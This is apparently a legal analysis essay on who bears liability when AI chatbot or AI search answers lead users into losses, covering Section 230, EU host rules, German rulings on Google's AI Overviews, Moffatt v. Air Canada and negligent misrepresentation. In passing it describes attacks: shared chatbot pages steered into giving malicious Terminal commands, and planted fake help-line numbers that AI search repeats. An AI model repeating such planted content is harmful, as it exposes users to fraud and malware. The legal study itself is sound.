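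More recent cases depend on whether the company helped to make the advertisement. A day after *Bouck*, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that another Californian judge had dismissed a similar suit because its plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the advertisements. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, choosing an advertisement's audience is protected distribution, but shaping the advertisement itself may not be protected. So a victim would want to know whether Google's AI had written or reworked the link's text. Even that might not be enough, because the advertisement led to a genuine Claude address and the harmful instructions were on Anthropic's site.

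Section 230 protects Google even if it fails to take some fairly easy precautions. Trend Micro recommends stricter verification for advertisements that lead to shared AI conversations, and Google could check whether the advertiser has any connection with the company whose website the link opens. This would also catch many hijacked advertiser accounts, because few of them would belong to Anthropic. Without Section 230, Google would find it hard to explain in a negligence case why such links were still running in July 2026, seven months after the first reports, but the law may well keep a court from ever considering that question.

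### Defence to liability, or immunity from suit?

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (10 August 2026) affects how far a victim's lawsuit can proceed before the companies' defence ends it. Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect young people. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, and Meta appealed immediately.

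A party in federal court must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. A narrow exception covers rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from suit. Meta argued that Section 230 gives websites such a right because it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read those words as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. They noted that Congress is explicit when it wants to spare someone a trial, and held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

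A judge can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230. But if the judge refuses, the company will usually have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers the defence. In a case over a shared page, that evidence would include the original conversation. An AI company would also have a reason to settle, to avoid disclosing the conversation and paying for a long case.

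The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) objects that small services will bear the same costs as Meta and will remove lawful speech to avoid them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar case, quoting the warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The worry about small hosts is reasonable, but Techdirt's title exaggerates, because the Ninth Circuit had never before decided whether companies could immediately appeal Section 230 losses, and a trial judge may still permit an early appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide how Section 230 applied to the claims.

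### The European rule: knowledge and removal

Trend Micro also recorded visits to the Claude pages from Italy and France, where the EU's Digital Services Act applies. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material stored by a user if the host does not know about it. To avoid damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it quickly removes the material. A complaint gives the host that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

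If someone in Milan pastes the command on Sunday, a researcher reports the page on Monday, and a second person pastes the command from the same page on Friday, the host is probably exempt from liability for the first loss but not for the second. The researcher's report would make no difference under Section 230, because American courts have generally followed *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which held that a host keeps its protection even after a complaint. A host that loses the European exemption is not automatically liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law, such as negligence.

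The European rule works less well against an attacker who publishes a hundred pages, because each page can do harm before anyone reports it. The Act forbids a general duty to monitor. But in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), under the earlier version of the exemption, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business should have recognised the illegality, including through its own investigations. By July, a victim could argue that Anthropic had removed enough fake "Apple Support" guides that it should have recognised another.

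Under the same judgment, a host loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the material. The court's example was a marketplace that helps a seller improve the presentation of an offer. Writing a user's text seems considerably more active, although an AI company would reply that the text was generated automatically and none of its staff knew about the page. The court does not appear to have ruled on a shared chatbot page. On paid links, it held in *Google France* (2010) that Google does not lose the exemption merely by taking payment, but could lose it by helping to draft the advertisement.

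### Was it careless to paste the command?

Huntress argues that "Users aren't being careless" because the victim had reason to trust the search engine, the website and the familiar format of a ChatGPT answer. The instructions also seemed reasonable, and people routinely copy Terminal commands from support forums. The usual advice to check a page's address would not have helped. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) makes this point about the later ChatGPT and Claude pages, where even a cautious person who checked the address would have seen the genuine domain.

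This argument is more convincing about trusting the page than about running the command. Eclectic Light notes that most of the command was unreadable, which should have worried anyone who looked at it. The password request was also slightly wrong, and it showed the password as the user typed, which a genuine Terminal request does not do. Huntress advises people never to run commands from unfamiliar sources and suggests asking an AI tool what a command does, but someone who believes ChatGPT has just explained the command has little reason to ask again.

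A court would compare the victim with a reasonable Mac owner, who may never have opened Terminal and would not know what a genuine password request looks like. By that standard, the December victim was perhaps a little careless. Someone who pasted the same command at work, on a computer holding clients' records, would deserve a larger share of the blame.

Who should pay also depends on when the user pasted the command. In March 2026 Apple added an alert, "Possible malware, Paste blocked", that lists chat agents among the sources of dangerous commands, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Users can override it by choosing "Paste Anyway". A person who did so in July would have ignored a specific warning and would probably bear more of the blame. But Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the alert is for people who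 don't regularly use Terminal. Many programmers looking for Claude Code would therefore not see it, although a court would expect them to know more about commands.

The companies have also helped make pasting commands seem normal. Anthropic's genuine instructions for Claude Code include a command to paste into Terminal, so the company could hardly argue that pasting a command from its own website was reckless. Eclectic Light's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) criticises Apple for telling system administrators to paste a "near-unintelligible command" only weeks after introducing the alert.

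If a jury found the user 20% at fault for a $100,000 loss, the user could in principle recover $80,000. But if Section 230 protects both the AI company and Google, only the attacker owes that money, and the user will probably bear the whole $100,000.

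## The Munich ruling that Google's AI answers are its own words

In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court held that two of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above many search results, were Google's own statements. Google's model writes these summaries from web pages whose owners take no part in the writing, whereas an attacker who steers a chatbot and then publishes the conversation is at least a co-author of the page. The two summaries contained false claims about two publishers, who sought an injunction but not damages, and the case involved no security breach. But many of the recommendations that lead to breaches are answers of the same kind.

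### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), someone searched on 20 January 2026 for a Munich publisher's online shop along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent name changes, and gave advice on dealing with unjustified bills. A search six days later produced similar accusations. Google's AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with what DW calls "genuinely shady companies". Both answers cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

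The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The answers later changed, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

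On 28 May the court prohibited Google from repeating eight accusations about the publisher, most of which also covered the subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The injunction is temporary, so the publishers needed only provisional evidence, and a sworn statement that they had no link to the other companies was enough. However, the court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. The publishers had not shown that the claim was false, and it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google.

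### Why the court held Google responsible

German courts have long been lenient with search engines. Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, an operator that only helps people find other people's pages must act once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews. It said the feature automatically displayed information from other websites, the links made that clear, and the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation. Google also submitted real customer complaints about late deliveries and poor service.

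The court treated the text as Google's own for two main reasons. The AI's answer had its own wording and order, with an introduction, a list of warning signs and advice. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court gave three reasons why the lenient rule did not apply. Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used, whereas a search engine cannot investigate every page written by others. People need search engines to find things online but can manage without the summaries. The rule would also have left the publishers with little protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim those owners had never made, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

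Google also argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can be liable for a front-page statement that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. This part of the judgment may be the most useful to someone who acted on a bad AI answer, because AI companies usually reply that the user should have checked.

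The court therefore classed Google as a direct "interferer", a status in German law that allows an injunction without proof of fault. Google also lost the exemption for hosts under the Digital Services Act. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, says the falsehood was "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability was not. The judges thought it might be reasonable to limit this liability by requiring checks only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

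Google said it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. No appeal decision appeared to have been published by early December 2026.

### Disagreement in Berlin, support in Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of AI Overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that an ordinary user recognises AI Overviews as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google did not steer what the answers contained.

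The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case depended on whether Google had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, which is a narrow test in EU law. The perfume company expressly did not argue that Google had ignored a notice, and its case did not require the AI to have invented anything. The courts do disagree about what readers understand, though. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favours the Berlin view, partly because AI answers depend on the user's prompt and on outside sources. That is a fair point, and the question is still open, but someone who asks for an airline's phone number expects one correct answer however they word the request.

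In September a court in Aachen agreed with the Munich ruling. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which was brought by a doctor. Searching his name in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, brought up a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes, all of which concerned another former professor. Google refused to act on his complaint, and a lawyer's letter did not help. The court issued an injunction less than four weeks after he learned of the error. It found that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have identified the mistake if given the doctor's objections. That check may not be reliable, though, since chatbots often agree with whoever objects.

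Companies may have another basis for suing in Germany. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that false AI answers can, under certain conditions, unlawfully impede competition.

### False help-line numbers and login addresses

Alex Rivlin lost money because Google's AI answer got one fact wrong. It gave him a scammer's phone number, which he called. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described scammers who planted false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, and on services such as YouTube and Yelp. Perplexity's AI search engine and Google's AI Overviews then gave such numbers to people asking how to reach Emirates. These reports show that the attack works, but not how often callers get a false number.

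In July 2025 the security company Netcraft reported asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains (the main part of a web address). The right brand owned 64, and unrelated businesses owned five. The other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, so an attacker could perhaps have taken some over, much as slopsquatters register invented package names. Because the figures count each domain once, they don't show how often the answers were wrong. The test is also now old. Newer assistants search the web more often, so they should invent fewer addresses, but they are more exposed to planted pages. For example, Netcraft found that Perplexity answered a question about logging in to the bank Wells Fargo with a fake page on a free Google website.

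The Munich court's reasoning applies very well to a web address that the AI invents. Suppose an AI Overview sends a bank's customer to a login page at an address that appears in none of its sources and that a criminal has registered. The claim that this is the bank's login page comes from Google's AI alone. The check the court had in mind, comparing the answer with its sources, would reveal the error.

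Google's liability is harder to establish when its AI copies a phone number. If a planted page gives a fraudster's number as the airline's help line, and the AI Overview repeats it, Google can say that it only passed on a stranger's claim. The Munich judgment partly answers this defence. Google had argued that some of the accusations came from customer reviews, and the court replied that Google had adopted them by putting them into its own words. But a phone number can't be paraphrased, so a caller who sued would have to rely on the sentence around it, in which Google's AI presents the number as the airline's.

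The check would not help either, because the answer and the planted page agree. Google would need to compare the number with the airline's own website. That seems quite feasible when the business is a large company with a well-known web address, and a court could reasonably expect it once the airline has complained. It would be harder to verify a small hotel's number if the hotel's only website is out of date.

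Errors can also combine the two, as when the AI takes a real number from a page about one company and attaches it to another company with a similar name. That is essentially what happened to the publishers, and Google should be responsible for the false connection even though every detail came from somebody else.

### What the caller could recover

Like the Munich publishers, the airline could document the answer, complain and ask for an injunction. This would protect future customers but would not return money to people who had already called.

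To get damages under German tort law, callers would normally have to prove that Google was at fault. The main rule in section 823 of the Civil Code would be another obstacle, because it protects health, property and similar rights but not money alone, and card fraud usually causes pure economic loss. Under section 675, a person who gives advice or a recommendation is not liable for the consequences of someone following it, unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. The Munich ruling therefore removes one of Google's defences but does not itself give the callers a claim.

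As with shared chatbot pages in Europe, the strength of a victim's case could also depend on whether they called before or after the airline complained. A later caller would have good evidence that Google was careless, while an earlier one would need to show that Google should have prevented the answer.

### American courts and a company's own AI text

In the United States, the corresponding question is whether Section 230 protects a company when its own AI wrote the text. No appeals court there appears to have answered it. The closest rulings concern Meta's advertisements. The Section 230 defence failed in *Bouck*, which was later dismissed on other grounds. It succeeded in *Suddeth v. Meta*, also decided in March 2026. Eric Goldman's blog attributes that result to the plaintiffs' focus on how Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements.

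The suits over AI answers have so far said little about Section 230:

- *Walters v. OpenAI* ended in May 2025 with a judgment for OpenAI. ChatGPT had invented an accusation that a radio host, Mark Walters, embezzled money from a gun-rights group. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law and did not rely on Section 230.
- *Battle v. Microsoft* went to arbitration in 2024. Microsoft's Bing had merged an aerospace expert with a convicted terrorist of a similar name.
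- *Wolf River Electric v. Google* concerns an AI Overview that told people Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company. The company sued in 2025, and no court had ruled on the merits by the end of that year.

In *Walters*, the Georgia judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and held that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the accusation as fact. The Munich court, by contrast, gave users' general awareness of AI errors almost no weight. The facts also differed. The only person who saw the accusation against Walters was a journalist who quickly established that it was false, whereas a defrauded caller has believed the answer.

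Older search-engine cases favour Google. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a search result ran together two entries from a list of court cases, putting a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child". A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only made automated edits to somebody else's text. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), dishonest locksmiths gave misleading information about their locations, which search engines turned into pins on a map. Another appeals court held that converting the information into a different format did not make the search engines its authors. Google would cite the locksmiths' case if a case about a planted help-line number reached an American court.

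Both cases support the wider argument that an AI answer only restates what others have written. Crowell & Moring compare a content-neutral algorithm to a pipe that delivers other people's posts. They rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithms as agnostic about content, although that case was about aiding terrorism and the court did not interpret Section 230. In Fortune (2025), the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke expects courts to keep extending Section 230's protection as far as they can.

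Daily Journal replies that the argument should fail if the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that this does not excuse them from defamation. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it will not protect content that ChatGPT creates, according to the magazine Reason. His opinion does not bind judges, but it follows the statute's wording closely. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when a company asks for an early dismissal.

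The reply to the restatement argument is convincing when the AI invents a login address, because nobody else wrote it. It is much weaker when a fraudster plants a false number and the AI adds a sentence around it. An American court could well hold Google responsible for the invented address but protect it for the planted number, even if both victims lost the same amount. The bank customer would still have to show that Google was careless.

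Reason also raises the possibility that a chatbot could count as the separate "information content provider" that Section 230 requires. The company would then be immune from liability for its own product's words, and the product cannot be sued. Volokh warns that this would leave a libelled person with no recourse. The Munich judges rejected Google's argument partly to avoid the same outcome.

### The free-speech defence

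AI companies have also claimed the protection of free speech. This mattered in Munich because the court treated some of the accusations, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh or poorly reasoned. The judges accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the text, so it did not express anyone's conviction. Google also offered the feature mainly as a business, and the opinions rested on false facts.

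The defence would be weaker still for a help-line number, which is simply right or wrong.

American free-speech law protects defendants more. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, and public figures must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The judge in *Walters* applied these standards to ChatGPT and found that OpenAI had been neither careless nor reckless. OpenAI therefore benefited from constitutional rules without the judge having to decide whether a chatbot's output expresses anybody's views, a question the judge in *Garcia* had left open.

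The free-speech defence is awkward to combine with Section 230. To claim the statute's protection, Google has to say the words are someone else's, but a company claiming its own right to free speech would normally say they are its own. The Third Circuit used this tension against TikTok in *Anderson*, and Crowell & Moring warn that a platform can put both protections at risk together. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies partly avoided the problem by relying on its users' right to receive information.

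That argument deserves some weight in general, because heavy liability could lead AI services to refuse useful answers. But it is weak for false help-line numbers, which are no use to callers. If Google cannot confirm a number, it can link to the company's contact page instead.

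## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of careless advice

Someone who loses money by believing an AI's answer needs damages, rather than the injunction the Munich publishers wanted. In Canada, England and the United States, the natural claim is negligent misrepresentation. The best-known chatbot case of this kind concerned an airline ticket.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price for the outbound ticket and, five days later, for the return. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page explaining that Air Canada's policy excluded requests made after travel. An employee later admitted that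 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have made the damages C$20 too low.)

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers.

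The decision is a weak precedent. It does not bind other courts, and the law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called the analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other specialists. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they protected the airline. Air Canada also did not explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may have been much simpler than today's assistants. The result is still probably right, and DLA Piper find the Hamm ruling against the German medical practice consistent with it.

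### What the claimant has to prove

Rivers applied a five-part test from Canada's Supreme Court. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and made it carelessly. The claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

The duty comes from the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay for the advertising it had ordered. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference, the client collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The agency had no contract with Heller, but the House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care without one if they have taken responsibility for the information and know that the other person will rely on it. The agency's claim failed because Heller had given the reference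 "without responsibility".

The American version is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that many state courts have adopted. As the Tennessee courts quote it, the section covers false information that someone supplies in the course of business "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". The supplier is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care and the recipient was justified in relying on the information.

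The word "business" could exclude some victims of bad security advice. The bookkeeper has a good argument that the section covers her because she was repairing a spreadsheet for work, but someone clearing disk space on a home computer may not. The section may also not apply to an unpaid volunteer who writes open-source software, since the supplier must be acting in the course of a business or job or have some other financial interest. A company that offers a free chatbot still meets that requirement because the chatbot is part of its business.

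### Why ordinary negligence may not be enough

An infostealer usually causes pure economic loss, which courts rarely compensate in an ordinary negligence claim, mainly because financial harm can spread to far more people than physical harm such as a car crash. One careless statement about a company, for example, can mislead every bank and investor who hears it and cause losses that nobody could have predicted.

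Negligent misrepresentation is an exception because the defendant gave the information for someone to rely on, which limits the number of possible claimants. *The Expanding Scope of Providers of Information* (Brown, 2023) describes how Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted section 552 in *Bilt-Rite Contractors v. The Architectural Studio* (2005). The claimant there could sue for purely economic loss without a contract with the defendant.

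The difference can decide a technology case. In *PC Connection, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2023), PC Connection sued IBM in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire over IBM's advice on replacing business software and its work on the project. IBM had estimated that the project would take 17 months and cost $9.2 million, but it exceeded both estimates and delivered a system with defects. The judge dismissed the negligence claim because IBM had no duty in tort separate from its contract, but he let part of the negligent misrepresentation claim continue.

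Some victims can avoid the rule by showing that they lost property. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports a Massachusetts decision about ransomware that deleted a design company's data until the company paid the ransom. The judge held that a complete loss of data was tangible enough to count as property damage, and refused to dismiss the company's negligence claims. This argument would help victims of an infostealer less, because an infostealer leaves the original files in place.

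### Whose statement is it?

Air Canada used its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and its maker has no view on most of those subjects. This difference may well be the biggest obstacle to her claim in England.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement gives the most detailed English guidance on liability for a chatbot's statements. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to find that the developer of a model or application "makes" a statement to a chatbot's users. It expects liability to fall on a business that presents a chatbot as speaking with the business's authority, for example in customer service. Slaughter and May add that someone who merely passes on AI output, presented as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not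 responsible for its accuracy.

On this view, the bookkeeper might have no misrepresentation claim against either the model provider or the tool integrator. The position seems reasonable for a chatbot that people use for everything from poems to recipes. It is less convincing for a tool sold specifically to write commands or fix security settings, because people buy it for its answers. The Munich court, applying different law, also held Google responsible for AI text that nobody at Google had chosen.

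English claimants would have two other arguments. The first is that the company makes implied representations about how it built and tested its assistant. The Taskforce accepts that this is possible even where the company does not adopt each answer. If a company advertises that its assistant checks commands for malware and the assistant does not, the user can sue over the advertisement. The second argument applies when the user asks about the company's own product. Someone who asks a company's chatbot how to install its coding tool or recover an account is in much the same position as Moffatt.

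Safety updates could also create a duty. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's view that an application developer is more likely to have assumed responsibility if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. They acknowledge that this might discourage updates, but think the fear of liability for not updating would outweigh that effect. That is probably true of large companies, which would struggle to explain why they had left a known danger in place.

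American courts would concentrate on who was meant to receive the information. In *Onita Pacific Corp. v. Trustees of Bronson*, a court compared three tests for who can sue:

- The strictest, from the New York case *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), requires a relationship close to a contract.
- Section 552 allows claims by a person, or one of a limited group of people, whom the supplier meant to guide or knew the information would reach.
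- The broadest test covers everyone who could foreseeably rely on the information.

Courts generally disfavour one such test, and only two jurisdictions had adopted it, according to an opinion reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *B. Economic Harm*.

An assistant with hundreds of millions of users may still pass the section 552 test, because the software writes each answer for the one person who asked. The audience for a particular command is therefore smaller than the audience for almost any professional report. The company will reply that none of its staff knew about her or her spreadsheet, but that argument is not very strong, because the company built the assistant to answer individual questions. If she pays for a subscription, she would probably satisfy even the strictest test, though her contract may cap the damages.

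Her clients could not use this claim, because they never saw the assistant's answer and so could not have relied on it. They would have to sue for ordinary negligence, which sometimes succeeds. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that a federal judge let students and teachers pursue negligence claims against Movate over the 2024 breach of PowerSchool, an education platform. The breach exposed the data of nearly 50 million people.

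Agents create a similar gap. If an agent finds and installs a malicious package without showing the user anything, nobody has relied on a statement about that package. The user relied on the agent to do the job properly, so a claim about a defective product or service seems to fit better. Negligent misrepresentation may therefore become less useful as people let agents do more of their work.

### Was the company careless?

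Rivers found Air Canada careless largely because it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He did not identify a mistake in how the airline had built or tested its chatbot. His reasoning was fair for a company's statement about its own refund policy, which the company could easily check. A general assistant answers questions about millions of subjects, so a court would probably want evidence of a particular failure.

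A Chinese case shows how a company could win on this point. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. When Liang proved the answer wrong, the system offered compensation and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for almost 10,000 yuan and lost. Song and Wang explain that the developer had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about mistakes. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the Chinese courts' approach as strict on illegal content but "pragmatic on accuracy".

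Under the Hangzhou court's test, a company could still be liable if its AI suggests a malicious package. If most competitors check packages against lists of known malware, a company that does not fails the test.

The user also has to prove what the assistant said. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Asking the assistant again may produce a different answer, and the malware might have deleted the user's files, so the company's logs could be the only record. A&O Shearman say that English courts may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty.

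### Can a disclaimer defeat the claim?

*Hedley Byrne* itself suggests that a disclaimer can prevent liability, since Heller, the bank in that case, avoided liability by giving its advice "without responsibility". AI companies would rely on their standard warnings in the same way.

English law has become less favourable to such defendants since 1963. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a lender failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer relied on the report, and part of the chimney later fell through the ceiling. The surveyor had disclaimed liability, but the House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The judges considered whether the buyer could practically have paid for another opinion, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could more easily insure against the loss. Consumers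 now have similar protection under a 2015 statute.

Those questions have mixed answers for an AI assistant. The company can insure against the loss more easily than the bookkeeper can, and it would be absurd to hire a security consultant to approve one command. But a second opinion from another assistant costs almost nothing, and the company could fairly say that answering any question from anyone is much harder than inspecting a chimney. A court would probably enforce the disclaimer against a claim that the assistant had misremembered an obscure setting. It should be more reluctant to enforce it if the company had skipped a cheap malware check.

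Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* argues that contract terms and fixed warnings alone should not define a provider's responsibilities. If a company markets its product as an "intelligent assistant", the article suggests, users can arguably expect the service a human secretary would give. That seems a sensible minimum, but it would not help much with security breaches, because few people would expect a secretary to recognise a malicious command. A company that advertises its assistant as a skilled programmer invites users to expect more.

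As with OpenClaw's documentation, a general warning should also count for less if the product contradicted it, for example by calling the command safe. *Moffatt* offers only limited support for this argument, because Air Canada's chatbot does not seem to have had a prominent warning.

### Experts and novices

A novice like the bookkeeper usually has a better excuse for relying on the assistant than a system administrator who understands the command. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the Taskforce considers a non-commercial user less likely than a commercial one to share the blame. The bookkeeper falls between the two, since she was working but had no technical training.

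The user's expertise probably matters less than how easily they could have checked the advice. A web developer who didn't look at a package's registry page has a poor excuse, but the same developer might reasonably trust what the assistant says about an obscure firewall setting that would take a day to test.

Section 552A of the Restatement bars a misrepresentation claim completely if the recipient was negligent in relying on the information, so an administrator who was 40% to blame would recover nothing. Many states now apply comparative fault instead. Where the older rule still applies, companies have a strong reason to argue first that the reliance was negligent.

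### A security assessor and a help desk

Two disputes over human security services show how courts might treat an AI that does similar work.

In *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), in the US District Court for the District of Arizona, a bank sued a security assessor over its approval of a payment processor, CardSystems. Merrick Bank would not let CardSystems process card payments until the company met Visa's security rules. Savvis assessed CardSystems and in June 2004 recommended that Visa recognise it as fully compliant. Merrick then let CardSystems start work. Hackers later broke in and may have compromised 40 million card numbers. An investigation found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years, including when Savvis approved it. Merrick claimed $16 million, according to Hunton's *Liability for data security auditors*.

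Savvis argued that Merrick was just one of many banks that might have seen its report, which was marked "Not for redistribution" on every page. Merrick alleged that it belonged to a small group of banks waiting for this certificate, and that Savvis intended the report to influence them. The judge let Merrick's claims for negligence and negligent misrepresentation continue. The same court had dismissed negligence claims over the same report by an insurer of credit unions, because the credit unions were no different from everyone else in the card system. No court appears to have gone on to rule on whether Savvis was actually careless, so the case mainly helps show who can sue.

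An AI agent that scans a company's network and reports that the network is secure does much the same job as Savvis. If the operator knows that a particular bank is waiting for the result, the bank can draw a good comparison with the Savvis case. The comparison is much weaker for an assistant that answers a general question about passwords, because it has inspected nothing.

The other dispute is between Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, and its help-desk contractor, Cognizant. Clorox accuses Cognizant of giving employees' passwords to hackers who telephoned and asked for them, leading to a cyberattack in 2023. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes call transcripts in the complaint, in which staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. Clorox wants $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage,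 according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably, and blames Clorox's own security.

In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim for intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains that the contract capped damages but made an exception for gross negligence. The judge treated handling passwords as a critical security function rather than a minor administrative task, so the alleged failures could fall within the exception. No trial verdict or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

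*Clorox* is about skipping a basic check more than about advice. It would be most relevant to a company whose AI help desk resets passwords for anyone who asks. But it could also help a business whose coding assistant recommended a package already on public malware lists, if its contract had a similar exception. Calling the assistant a convenience tool would not necessarily make that failure minor.

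### Why American courts reject "computer malpractice"

Doctors, lawyers and accountants must show the skill of a competent member of their profession, and clients can sue them for malpractice if they do not. Computer specialists also give advice that their clients cannot judge, but American courts have "almost universally rejected" a similar claim against them, according to Tobey (2018).

In *Ferris & Salter, P.C. v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2012), a law firm had hired Findlaw to run its website. Findlaw's staff broke the link that forwarded enquiries to the firm, which missed 730 emails over more than a year and said it had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the firm's professional negligence claim for the usual reasons, which are that states do not license computer consultants and that the occupation has no standard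 training or binding code of ethics. Courts applying the law of New York, Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania had reached the same conclusion. The firm could still sue for breach of contract.

The reasoning is a sensible way to decide who belongs to a profession, but a poor way to decide who needs protection. Clients rely on security consultants, licensed or not, because they cannot do the work themselves. The label "professional" also matters in practice because some states exempt professional services from the rule against compensating pure economic loss.

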